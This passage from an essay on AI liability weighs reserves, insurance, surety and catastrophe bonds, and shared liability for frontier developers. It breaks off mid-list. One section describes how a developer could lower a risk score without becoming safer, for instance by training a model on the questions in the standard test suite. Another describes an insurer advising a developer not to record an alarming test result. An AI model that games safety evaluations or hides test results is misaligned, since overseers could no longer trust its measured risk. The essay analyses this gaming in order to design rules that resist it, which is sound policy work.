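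Banks in that model also divide into careful ones that take little risk and careless ones that take a lot. If AI companies behave the same way, evidence that a company tests poorly would also be evidence that it chose a risky system. The running example has no such link, because its developer can test well and still choose a risky system.

### What makes idle money costly

In the earlier example, a reserve cost shareholders 6% a year, but this overstates the cost to society. Investors demand a high return because AI companies are risky, and holding a large sum in government bonds makes a company less risky. In an idealized market, shareholders would accept a lower return on the money held in bonds, and k would be close to zero.

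Real markets add several costs. The company may pay tax on the interest. Selling new shares involves fees, and investors who know less than the founders may underpay. A start-up that cannot raise more money has to give up projects to fund the reserve. If it sets aside $100 million that would have produced $130 million in a year, and the bonds return only $104 million, the reserve costs it $26 million and k is 26%.

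Ahnert, Chapman and Wilkins (2018), in *Should Bank Capital Regulation Be Risk Sensitive?*, assume that a banker's own funds are costly because the banker prefers to spend them now. They suggest the underlying reason may be that only some investors take part in share markets. Their results and the $1.67 billion figure here both depend on the assumption that own funds are costly.

The offshore oil industry provides a rough estimate of what financial assurance costs weaker companies. A 2024 US rule would have required them to provide $6.9 billion in new assurance, mostly in bonds, to cover the cost of removing old wells and platforms. In March 2026, the Interior Department proposed a rollback that would reduce that amount by about $6.2 billion, according to the Federal Register (2026). The department expects this to save $484 million a year, as reported in Offshore's *US Interior Department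 announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). The annual saving is nearly 8% of the $6.2 billion, and at a rate of 8% a year the best reserve in the running example is $1.06 billion.

The 8% is probably too high for k, because a bond premium includes payment for the losses the surety expects when companies default, and somebody would bear those losses anyway. The estimate also comes from a department arguing for repeal. According to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations*, the government never fully implemented the 2024 rule, so nobody has observed what it would have cost.

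A large company with $50 billion in government bonds could relabel $1.67 billion of them as a reserve at almost no cost. But if victims could already seize those bonds, the company would have no more to lose than before. A reserve is therefore cheapest for the companies whose testing it changes least. Its main effect on them is to stop owners from taking the money out before victims can claim it.

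The reserve should also hold assets whose value does not depend on AI. If a $1.67 billion reserve were held in shares of AI companies and those shares fell by 40% after an accident, only $1 billion would be left for victims. A developer that foresaw this would spend $23 million on testing instead of $28 million.

### Developers a requirement would exclude

A developer that cannot raise the reserve has to leave the business, and society may lose something valuable. In Shavell's models of minimum assets, a developer enters if its gain exceeds its testing costs plus the damages it expects to pay, but society benefits only if the gain exceeds testing costs plus all of the expected harm.

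| Developer's assets | It enters if it gains more than | Society benefits if it gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $17 million | $507 million |
| $1 billion | $33 million | $123 million |
| $5 billion | $49 million | $59 million |
| $10 billion | $56 million | $56 million |

A requirement of $1 billion usefully excludes a developer that has $200 million in assets and stands to gain $100 million. It also excludes a developer with the same assets that stands to gain $600 million, although society would be better off keeping it. Shavell showed in 2002 that, where assets are fixed and unrelated to gains, a requirement can be worthwhile only if the average gain is below the expected harm from a developer that takes no care, which here is $1 billion.

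If developers can raise money, a requirement excludes fewer of them. Shavell noted in 2005 that the best requirement is then higher, though it should stay below the harm as long as raising money costs something. In the running example, a developer that raises $1.67 billion bears $28 million in testing, $10 million in expected damages and $50 million in holding costs, or $88 million in total. It leaves if it would gain less than that. With fewer assets of its own and no reserve, it would have cost society more than $88 million, so society loses nothing when it leaves.

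The main losses come from shutting out developers whose models would benefit society. Investors may refuse to fund a good developer because they cannot judge its product, or the system may be far less dangerous than the requirement presumes. Suppose a small company's model earns $5 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage, the most it could do. Its expected harm is $2 million a year, so society gains $3 million. A flat $1.67 billion reserve would cost the company $50 million a year and close it down. A hundred such closures would cost society $300 million a year.

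The offshore rule suggests that a financial test can burden small companies more than large ones. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, cites official estimates that in 2021, 109 of 129 large companies but only 44 of 407 small ones had a credit rating good enough to avoid extra assurance. Small operators told the office that surety companies would not issue bonds for a fee alone and wanted substantial collateral, in which case a bond ties up cash much as a reserve does.

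The office, which was arguing for the rollback, also estimates that more than 300 small businesses may have given up their offshore leases. It concedes that many conditions probably contributed. The figure shows that small companies were leaving, but not how many left because of the rule.

Developers of open-weight models, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to run, face a further difficulty because much of the benefit goes to users who pay nothing. Suppose a model is worth $300 million a year to its users, earns its developer $10 million and causes $100 million of expected harm. Society gains from its release, but the developer will not pay $50 million a year to hold a reserve. A public grant toward the cost of holding the reserve could keep such a model available while leaving the developer's own money at risk.

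Exempting all open-weight models would be a mistake. Developers cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so claims may arise for as long as people use them. A small team can also publish a dangerous model. An exemption should depend on the harm a model could do, not on its developer's size or business model.

### When the victims are customers

Shavell objects to minimum asset rules for accidents that hurt only customers because prices can already make sellers account for those losses. If customers can see how safe a product is and how much its seller could pay in damages, they reduce what they will pay for it by the losses they expect to bear themselves. A developer with $1 billion in assets and a model that could cost its customers $10 billion would then effectively bear the other $9 billion through lower prices. It would spend $46 million on testing even without an asset requirement.

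If customers can see a developer's assets but not its testing, extra testing does not raise the price it can charge, and the developer spends only $23 million on testing. A requirement still makes matters worse in Shavell's model, because it can only prevent sales that both sides wanted. Customers already know that a seller with few assets takes less care, and they buy only if the product is worth the risk.

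Sellers will also reveal their assets voluntarily if they can prove them. The richest sellers disclose first so they can charge more, then the next richest follow, until customers assume that any seller who discloses nothing has few assets. Shavell found an exception when sellers cannot prove their assets. Customers may then avoid safe sellers along with risky ones, and a minimum asset rule can revive the market by removing the risky sellers. But a government that can check assets to enforce such a rule could publish them instead.

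*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies related reasoning to companies that build products on someone else's AI model. These companies bear costs when the model is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among them generally increases the provider's spending on safety. The analysis assumes that the companies are alike and covers only the costs they bear themselves, so it does not show that third parties would be protected.

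Many accidents would hurt both customers and other people. If customers bear $4 billion of the $10 billion harm and a $1 billion reserve is shared in proportion to losses, customers are left with $3.6 billion in uncompensated losses. Customers who can judge the developer's testing will pay less if it tests less, so the developer acts as if it had $4.6 billion at stake, the reserve plus those losses, and spends $38 million on testing. If customers cannot judge the testing, it spends $23 million.

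A small developer that sells a billing model to hospitals may need no reserve if a failure would hurt only the hospitals, because they would pay less for a model they distrust. That argument is weaker for open-weight models. Users can decline to download a model they distrust, but because it is free, their caution has little effect on the developer's income, and it doesn't protect other people the model might harm.

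### A flat sum or a risk-based reserve

A risk-based reserve, whose size rises with the measured danger of a developer's systems, could spare harmless models and demand more for dangerous ones. In the running example, the measure should be the cost of an accident, H. The chance of an accident before testing drops out, since testing brings it down to 10/R in any case. The best reserve becomes

R = (√(100 + 40·k·H) − 10) / 2k

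where H is in millions. At a holding cost of 3%, it compares with a flat sum as follows.

| Cost of an accident | Best reserve | Total cost at the best reserve | Total cost at a flat $1.67 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $430 million | $51 million | $83 million |
| $10 billion | $1.67 billion | $138 million | $138 million |
| $100 billion | $5.6 billion | $387 million | $678 million |

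If an accident would be ten times as costly, the reserve needs to be only three or four times as large. Requiring the same reserve from every developer works worst for those that could cause the most harm, because a developer that could cause $100 billion of harm would hold far too little.

These gains require the regulator to measure H. Ahnert and colleagues model a regulator that sees only a noisy signal of how much a bank's project would lose if it failed. If the signal is too noisy, the best policy is the same requirement for every bank. If it is accurate enough, the regulator should set a higher requirement when the signal indicates large losses, to drive out bad projects. As accuracy improves further, the gap between the two requirements should shrink, because the regulator catches bad projects more often and can deter them with a smaller penalty.

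For example, suppose a dangerous system would earn its developer $100 million a year before the cost of the reserve, and that a system rated safe requires a $1 billion reserve, which costs $30 million a year to hold. If ratings are right 60% of the time, the reserve for a system rated dangerous must be $4.9 billion to make dangerous systems unprofitable on average. Developers of safe systems would be wrongly rated 40% of the time and would pay an average of $77 million a year. If ratings are right 90% of the time, the reserve for a system rated dangerous falls to $3.6 billion and the average cost to developers of safe systems falls to $38 million. As in the banking model, this assumes that a developer must commit itself before it learns its rating.

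Since outsiders still struggle to judge even one company's safety tests, ratings of worst-case harm are probably closer to poor than to good. Requiring the same reserve for all models above some level of ability, or using a few broad bands, seems safer for now than a finely graded scale. Bank regulators also started simply, with a first international standard in 1988 that sorted loans into five risk categories.

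### Who measures, and how developers could lower the score

The developer knows most about its systems, but it also gains from a low score. In the table above, a developer that could cause $100 billion of harm but reports $10 billion reduces its reserve from $5.6 billion to $1.67 billion. It saves $118 million a year in holding costs and $12 million in testing. If audits catch 20% of false reports, the fine must be at least $650 million to make honesty worthwhile. If they catch only 5%, the fine must be at least $2.6 billion, which is more than the $1.67 billion the developer would hold in reserve.

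*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) proposes a minimum capital requirement that does not depend on reported risk, for cases where supervisors have limited power to detect or punish dishonest banks. The minimum reduces what a bank can gain by lying and leaves it with more money to pay a fine. If false reports could lower an AI developer's reserve by no more than 27.5%, the developer would still hold $4.1 billion and would save only $50 million by lying. Even with a 5% chance of detection, a $1 billion fine would be enough to deter this, and the developer could pay it.

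Audits should concentrate on developers that report little danger. Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, finds that the banks with the least capital need the most auditing, even though they are safe, because risky banks would like to pass as safe. Supervision is hard even where the data are good. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, finds that current penalties encourage banks to under-report risk.

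A developer may report its current system accurately, receive a low reserve requirement, and then increase the risk without disclosing it by giving the system new tools or releasing it more widely. The score should therefore reflect how the system is currently used and change when that use changes.

### Two proposals modeled on bank capital

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) sets out the most detailed risk scores of this kind for AI. "Macro-prudential" rules address dangers that build up across a whole industry. The proposal covers models that laboratories use internally, and its buffers are operational: more testing, independent audits, tighter network isolation and slower deployment. To use the scores for a financial reserve, a government would have to add a way to convert them into dollars.

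The main score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies three factors:

C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A measures a system's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R (which does not stand for the reserve here) measures its reach relative to the most widely used one. Both range from 0 to 1. Low scores on two other measures increase the buffer. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

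A developer could lower each part of this assessment without making its system safer:

- It could train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, cutting C by more than it cuts dangerous abilities.
- It could ship a model without network access and let customers add it, halving A on paper.
- It could buy many cheap hours of testing. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 5,000 hours with access only through the public interface count as much as 1,000 hours with full access to the model's internals.
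- It could train the model on the kinds of questions in the standard test suite.

Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way the system could fail. To counter it, Mehta proposes using standard tables for the factors, publishing both the laboratory's own score and the standard one, and requiring outside audits. There is a precedent in current bank rules, which don't let a bank use its own models to reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of the standard figure. Mehta would also discount repeated tests of the same weakness and set a minimum for R, so that a powerful model in isolation does not count as harmless.

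Another weakness of the relative scale is that if a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, everyone else's A falls by half, even though their systems are no less dangerous. In a financial version, developers could then withdraw money from their reserves just as the industry became riskier. Mehta's proposal to raise all buffers when capabilities surge might offset this, but only if the increase were large enough.

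Mehta acknowledges that the banking analogy is imperfect in several ways. Auditors cannot check an AI system's capability against a balance sheet. No market continually reprices a laboratory's risk, and AI abilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. There is also no equivalent of a central bank rescue for a misaligned system that has spread. Precise-looking ratios could therefore give false assurance. The proposal also assumes that major laboratories will comply, so it is little help in dealing with those that are unwilling.

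Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader, proposed a simpler plan on the forum LessWrong, in which AI companies would hold capital equal to a share of what they earn from selling tokens, the units of text their models process. In his illustrative figures, the share is 1% to 3% for narrow systems with mostly verified outputs, 5% to 10% for audited general models, and 20% to 35% or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify.

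Revenue is easy to audit but a poor measure of possible harm. A company with $10 billion in token revenue would hold up to $3.5 billion in the top tier. A start-up with $50 million would hold at most $17.5 million at the same rate, even if its model could do just as much damage. In the running example, that is too little to make it test at all. An open-weight developer that sells no tokens would hold nothing. Companies could also reduce their reserves by moving revenue into subscriptions or consulting.

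The share of verified outputs can also be manipulated. A model could produce a million routine answers that software can prove correct and one dangerous answer that it can't prove correct. Chatwell accepts that formal proof is not the same as alignment, and would combine it with adversarial testing and other evidence.

One commenter objected that banks hold capital because they create financial risks, while people worried about AI fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but said that money is tangible and is probably the only penalty policymakers can threaten. His answer works for disasters after which courts still function and owners still care about their wealth. The objection is right about extinction, because the owners would already lose everything and a reserve would give them no further reason for caution.

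### Avoiding the requirement

A rich company can put a dangerous model into a subsidiary with few assets. A parent with $50 billion that would have spent $46 million on testing might then act like a company with $100 million and spend nothing. A reserve requirement limits this tactic because the subsidiary must hold at least the required amount. But the subsidiary has no reason to hold more, so with a $1.67 billion reserve it would spend $28 million on testing. Under a risk-based rule, a group could also split its models among subsidiaries that each fall below the threshold, unless the regulator counts the subsidiaries together.

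Lawmakers can make the parent company liable for whatever its subsidiary cannot pay. Shavell explains that this improves decisions about whether to engage in a dangerous activity, because the assets of both companies are at stake. It also improves care if the parent can observe how careful the subsidiary is, as an AI company that shares engineers with its subsidiary usually could. An outside lender held liable in the same way often could not observe this, and it might charge the developer more to cover its own liability, leaving the developer with fewer assets at stake. Parents or lenders may also reduce their own capital to limit their exposure, so Shavell notes that making them liable for only part of the harm can be better.

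A developer could also avoid the reserve requirement by selling its model to a company with little money. US offshore law keeps earlier owners of a lease liable for cleanup obligations that arose while they held it. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that sellers therefore investigate buyers and often demand bonds from them. One small company had already bought more than $1 billion of such bonds, and the 2024 rule could have made it buy a second set for the same leases. An AI law could similarly keep the original developer liable after a sale and count the developer's assets toward the buyer's requirement. This would suit private sales better than open-weight releases, where the developer cannot choose or investigate the people who download the model.

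Owners can also take money out of a company through dividends, loans to affiliates or inflated fees for computing. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, but only after a lawsuit. If an independent custodian holds the reserve and releases it only with the regulator's consent, the owners cannot remove it.

Relocation is harder to prevent. At 3% a year, a $5 billion reserve costs $150 million annually to hold, so a developer might move abroad to avoid the requirement. A government can reduce this incentive by applying the requirement to everyone who sells AI services in its market, wherever they are based. Mehta suggests that similar minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction, backed by mutual recognition and export controls, would deter much of this relocation.

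The best size also depends on the risk that developers relocate. Suppose a developer would accept a $1.67 billion reserve but might leave if the requirement were $5 billion. Abroad, it would have nothing at stake, do no testing and take the gamble. Compared with the smaller reserve, the larger one saves society $879 million if the developer stays and costs society $862 million if it leaves, so the larger requirement is worthwhile only if the chance of leaving is below about 50%. If foreign developers can still publish open-weight models that anyone in the country can download, the government gains little leverage over them by restricting market access.

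## Insurance, bonds and shared funds instead of own reserves

A developer that cannot set aside $1 billion could instead pay an insurer, a surety company, outside investors, rival developers or the government to take on some or all of the duty to compensate victims. Victims could collect as much as they would from a reserve, or more. The developer's incentive to test would depend on how much of the loss it still bore and on how well these backers could judge its work.

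Shavell found in 2005 that compulsory liability insurance tends to make the insured take more care when insurers can observe that care, and less when they cannot. In the running example, suppose a law makes the developer insure the whole $10 billion. An insurer that can judge the testing sets the premium equal to the payout it expects. Any test that prevents more harm than it costs then saves the developer money, so the developer spends $46 million on testing, the best amount for society.

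An insurer that cannot judge a developer's safety testing has to charge the same premium however much the developer tests. The developer then has no financial reason to test unless the policy has a deductible, the amount of any loss that the developer must pay before the insurer pays anything. With a $1 billion deductible, the developer has as much to lose as with a $1 billion reserve, so it spends the same $23 million on testing.

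| Arrangement | Testing | Chance of an accident | Premium | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion reserve, no insurance | $23 million | 1% | None | $33 million |
| Full insurance, insurer can judge testing | $46 million | 0.1% | $10 million | $56 million |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot judge testing | None | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $1 billion deductible, insurer cannot judge testing | $23 million | 1% | $90 million | $123 million |

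These premiums cover only expected payouts, and the first row leaves out the cost of holding the reserve. The deductible works only if the developer can pay it, so a regulator might still have to require a reserve equal to the deductible.

The policy with a deductible produces no more testing than the reserve, but it changes which models a developer releases. The developer bears the whole expected harm through its premium and deductible, so it releases a model only if it would gain more than $123 million. With the reserve alone, it would release a model for any gain above $33 million. Shavell drew the same distinction in 1986, arguing that liability insurance reduces excessive risky activity but can make care worse if insurers monitor care imperfectly.

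Insurers don't need perfect information to improve on a reserve. Suppose the developer keeps its $1 billion deductible, and better testing lowers its premium by only half of what the insurer saves. The developer then spends $40 million on testing, or $29 million if the premium falls by only a tenth of the saving. But the discount must reward tests that work, because a discount for the number of tests would encourage the same cheap, uninformative testing as a quota.

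Insurance can also discourage risky releases. The gamble described earlier earns $50 million and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. An insurer that covered $5 billion and noticed the riskier release would raise the premium by $50 million, which would cancel the gain. The developer's optimism would not lower the premium, because the insurer would set it using its own estimate of the risk.

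A developer with a $1 billion reserve has no reason to install the $20 million shutdown system from the earlier example, even though it would reduce expected harm by $80 million. An insurer that covered the whole loss could lower the premium by up to $80 million if the developer installed the system, and it could inspect the system more easily than it could judge an evaluation. Trout reads the theory as favoring asset requirements where a company controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it controls the size. He takes the claim about insurance from Kim and Koh, whose result applies poorly to ordinary liability insurance. The better argument for ordinary policies is that the insurer can inspect safety measures.

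A shared fund can also cost less than separate reserves. Ten developers with separate $1 billion reserves tie up $10 billion. If each has a 1% chance of an accident in a year, and the accidents are unrelated, a shared pool of $3 billion would fall short only about once in 500,000 years. At a holding cost of 3%, setting aside $7 billion less saves $210 million a year. The saving disappears if one fault can hit all ten developers at once. An undated memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, lists shared software, datasets and cloud regions among the ways this could happen.

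### How insurers watch and change behavior

According to a 2013 Cato Institute article, insurance can reduce moral hazard rather than create it, because insurers turn a vague threat of liability into concrete safety measures and have know-how that many companies lack. Insurers in other industries use several methods that could apply to AI.

Insurers audit their customers. For example, car insurers offer devices that record how a customer drives, and nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power plants. An AI insurer could ask for test records and the right to run its own evaluations, although it would face the same difficulties METR faced when it reviewed Anthropic's safety case.

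Insurers also set conditions for coverage. Some cyber insurers refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. An insurer needs less information to apply a condition than to set a risk-based premium, because it only has to check whether the defense exists. But a condition doesn't encourage precautions that the insurer did not think of.

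Insurers can refuse to pay after a serious breach of the policy, such as gross negligence. This preserves the developer's reason to take care but may leave victims with nobody to collect from. A compulsory scheme could make the insurer pay victims and then recover the money from the developer.

Exclusions are less helpful, because they return the loss to a developer that may be unable to pay and leave the insurer with no reason to examine the danger. Insurers often exclude catastrophes from their policies, or set low limits for them, to avoid losses they could not absorb. A developer could then be fully insured against copyright claims while nobody outside the company examined the risk of a cyberattack on the power grid.

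Some insurers fund safety research. American car insurers set up an institute that rated how well vehicles protected people in crashes, and insurers later lobbied the government to require airbags. An AI insurer might similarly fund research on evaluation methods, which every developer could then use.

Once an insurer has set a premium, any fall in the risk it covers increases its profit. In the running example, one insurer charges $90 million to cover losses above a $1 billion deductible. If it persuaded the developer to raise its spending on testing from $23 million to $46 million, it would save $81 million in expected payouts, so it could afford to pay for the extra tests itself.

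Competition can weaken this motive. At renewal, a rival insurer can offer the now safer developer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement. Insurers in a new market may also underprice policies at first to gain market share and collect data on losses. Trout sees advantages in an insurance monopoly because a single insurer keeps more of the benefit of its safety work.

An insurer can also cut payouts without making anyone safer. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff on cyber insurers whose hired lawyers helped clients hide damaging information. An AI insurer might likewise advise a developer not to write down an alarming test result, or not to run the test. Such advice is less useful under strict liability.

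Negligence liability can also discourage a monopoly insurer from funding safety research, because courts often judge care by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. The insurer could gain by helping the worst developers reach the usual standard, but lose by funding research that raised the standard for everyone. This is another reason strict liability suits insurance better.

### When monitoring outweighs moral hazard

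Trout proposes a two-step method for judging whether insurance will reduce harm on balance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain if insurance became mandatory. The company did not fund the research.

How much an insurer could improve companies' incentives depends on how far from ideal those incentives are without insurance. A developer with $10 billion at stake already spends $46 million on testing. It would halve that spending if it bought insurance with a $1 billion deductible from an insurer that could not judge its tests. A developer with $100 million at stake spends nothing on testing, so an insurer that could judge its tests could improve its incentives considerably, without any risk of reducing its testing.

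Trout finds several distortions in the frontier AI industry besides limited assets. Developers race for market share, and the benefits of their safety research spread to rivals. A serious accident at one company could damage the reputation of all of them. Founders tend to be optimistic, and the government might bail out a company it considered essential. These distortions are strongest for catastrophic harm to third parties. When the victims are customers, market pressure already gives developers some incentive to prevent harm, so insurance adds less.

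The second step is to ask whether insurers would make the effort. Trout considers who buys the policy, what risk it covers, who owns the insurer and how much competition the insurer faces. Close inspection is worthwhile for a few large clients but not for thousands of small ones. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. When losses are rare and very large, insurers also have to study the danger in advance, because they cannot wait for data. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have the best record of preventing losses, since the members keep the savings.

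Insurers struggle most with harms that appear long after the cause. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to enormous claims decades later. By then, some of the responsible companies no longer existed, and higher premiums could not change what the companies had done. Insurers also do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge. Before 2020, many property insurers had not foreseen claims from long lockdowns. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and coped fairly well.

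### A narrow mandate

Trout uses this framework to derive a mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers and cover only specified catastrophic risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, which could not exclude these risks. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

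Trout expects ordinary insurers to be reluctant to offer this cover. Based on conversations with them, he estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the insured sum, and that the market would probably fail for sums much above $500 million. He therefore argues that governments should encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten that, if they don't, insurers will have to create a joint underwriting association, in which they cover the risk together. Either body would probably have a monopoly and specialize in the dangers named in the law.

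Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that requires many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it and wait for data on small losses. The largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers. He expects such a mandate to do little for safety.

His objection to captives also applies to a developer's own reserve, because both leave the developer to judge its own risk. In his view, neither would correct overconfidence, slow the race or pay for shared research. A reserve still raises spending on testing if the developer judges its risk accurately.

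The $2 billion minimum is too low for premiums alone to deal with the largest dangers. An insurer that could judge testing perfectly, but could lose only $2 billion, would encourage $30 million of testing in the running example. It would charge only $20 million extra for the $50 million gamble, so the developer would still take it. The mandate would prevent the gamble only if the insurer refused to cover the release at any price. A mutual might do that to protect its members' reputation, but an insurer that cared only about expected profit would not.

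Trout answers three objections. The first is that insurers cannot tell one AI company's risk from another's. He accepts that distinguishing them will be hard, but argues that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members, that conditions of cover require less precision, and that even crude premiums based on the size and use of a system would discourage excessive deployment. He is right about deployment, but crude premiums do not encourage testing, because a developer charged $90 million for its size would pay the same amount however well it tested its model.

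Insurers might also lobby to restrict liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people also have influence, that courts may award higher damages against insured defendants, and that a study of US tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that the insurance lobby had driven them. The study is the strongest of these replies, but it covers an industry with many insurers and many kinds of client, whereas a monopoly insurer owned by AI developers would have a more concentrated interest in restricting liability.

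Private oversight might also displace public regulation. Trout points to cases where the two supported each other, as with airbags, and argues that the threat of government action keeps private oversight strict. He leaves a full analysis to future work. One safeguard would be to give the regulator the insurer's inspection reports so that the government builds its own expertise.

### An experiment with insured AI users

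Insurance may lead companies to use more AI by making it less risky for them. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated economy, where a language model made decisions for 300 companies that could buy AI services from four vendors. In one version, the companies could also insure themselves against losses from AI failures. To generate the failures, the researchers had an AI agent carry out tens of thousands of office tasks, such as drafting emails and cleaning up files, and recorded its mistakes.

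After 300 simulated days, 84% of companies used AI in the version with insurance, compared with 75% in the version without it. With insurance, an average of 1.3 companies went bankrupt instead of 4.3, and total capital was about 2% higher. These averages come from only three pairs of runs, in which the gain in adoption ranged from 6 to 13 percentage points.

The simulation cannot show whether insurance leads developers to test more or less, because the insured companies were AI users and the vendors had fixed levels of risk and no option to test. Both versions used the same AI failures, and Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant. The result does suggest that wider adoption could increase total harm even if no developer became less careful. If harm to third parties rose in proportion to AI use, the increase in adoption would raise it by about an eighth.

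### Layers of cover for nuclear power

The main precedent for insuring rare disasters at a few large companies is the US nuclear industry. Utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and no insurer would take on the risk alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy insurance, which insurers pooled their money to provide. The government covered larger losses, and the law limited what operators could owe. It also channeled liability to a single party, so insurers did not have to cover the same accident several times over.

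In 1975, Congress added a layer of coverage between the private insurance and the government. If the damages from an accident exceed the private insurance, every nuclear operator in the country must contribute to the rest. These contributions are called retrospective premiums because operators pay them only after an accident has happened.

In an AI version, five developers could each buy $500 million of insurance and promise up to $1 billion more if any of them causes a disaster. After a $10 billion accident, the insurer would pay $500 million, the developers would pay $5 billion between them, and the government or the victims would bear the remaining $4.5 billion. The developer at fault would lose $1 billion, the same as each of the others, so if nobody monitored its testing, it would spend the usual $23 million on testing. But victims would receive $5.5 billion instead of $1 billion.

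Nuclear insurers do monitor the plants they cover. Their pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs engineers who inspect each site and give it a rating that can raise its premium. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with reports from the government's nuclear regulator and with the industry's own safety index. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report had estimated once in 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so some of this accuracy may reflect caution rather than better knowledge.

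Insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, only after that accident. Operators must join the institute to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which uses the inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once told the regulator about warnings that a plant owner had not acted on, which led to the dismissal of the owner's two top executives.

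This history supports Trout's preference for mutuals, but it also shows how much the industry depended on public regulation. The institute's warnings were powerful because the regulator could revoke a license. Inspections are also more reliable when the technology changes slowly. A reactor may run for decades, while an AI developer can replace its main model within months and give the existing one new tools before then.

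*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a similar bargain for AI. Developers would have to carry insurance, and they alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for what the paper calls Critical AI Occurrences, which include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe. The paper argues that a cap well above $200 billion would reduce activity without making developers more careful. But Trout's later article estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so compensation for harm between the two figures would still depend on the developer's own assets. Exclusive liability also gives business customers less reason to be careful about where they deploy an AI agent.

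### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes an AI scheme centered on a retrospective layer like the nuclear industry's, though he models it on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Developers would not set money aside beforehand. A developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and the other frontier developers would then cover the remaining damages, in shares that depend on how risky each of them is.

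The developer that causes the accident has no more to lose than before, so its incentive to test does not change. Any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals. Suppose a developer with $1 billion could cause a $10 billion accident, for which four rivals would each have to pay $2.25 billion. If the developer raised its spending on testing from $23 million to $46 million, each rival would save about $20 million in expected payments. Together they would save $81 million, which is more than enough to pay for the extra tests. But no rival would pay the $23 million alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

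Friedman expects developers to solve this problem through agreements on safety practices, third-party audits and mutual insurance. He notes that many of the largest US law firms, though competitors, insure one another this way. He also expects developers to share tools for keeping AI systems under control, since each would benefit from its rivals' safety. He thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Rivals are well placed to judge a developer's tests because they run similar ones, but the developer might still refuse to show them its most valuable work.

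Trout points out that nuclear operators had shared liability for large accidents since 1975 but created their institute and mutual only after Three Mile Island. The gap was only four years, so it is weak evidence that shared liability would never have led them to cooperate. Still, a payment that may never fall due seems to have less effect than an annual premium.

Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. A careful developer with large models would then pay more than a reckless one with small models, and better testing would not reduce a developer's share. A formula based on audited safety practices would reward care, but it would bring back the problem of measuring quality.

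Friedman admits that letting a developer fail could be harmful if it was close to a safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous company bought its assets. He considers making rivals pay sooner, for example once a judgment passes a fixed sum. If the developer in the example had to pay only the first $500 million, its spending on testing would fall from $23 million to $16 million. Friedman would limit this moral hazard by treating the rivals' payments as loans to the developer.

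Shared liability also depends on rivals keeping their value after a disaster. If the accident led customers to abandon AI products generally, or governments to suspend them, the rivals that owed money could all be in financial trouble at the same time. Friedman also notes that the scheme has no effect if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

### Surety bonds and catastrophe bonds

With a surety bond, the surety company pays victims if the developer does not, then claims the money back from the developer. Its main concern is therefore whether the developer could repay it.

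A surety can tell from a rich developer's balance sheet whether it would be repaid, so it has little reason to look at testing. It has more reason to do so when the developer is poor. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets needs a $1 billion bond. If the surety cannot judge testing, the developer spends only $7 million on it, leaving a 5% chance of an accident. After an accident, the surety could recover only $200 million of its payment, so it must charge at least $40 million for the bond. If it could judge testing and adjust the fee, the developer would spend $23 million on testing and the fee would fall to $8 million.

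A surety that cannot judge a developer's safety testing may demand collateral instead, and the bond then ties up money much as a reserve does. Small offshore oil companies have reported such demands for collateral.

A catastrophe bond moves the loss to investors, who are usually hedge funds and other specialists. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how a developer could issue one:

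- The developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and holds the investors' money in safe assets.
- The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called a coupon.
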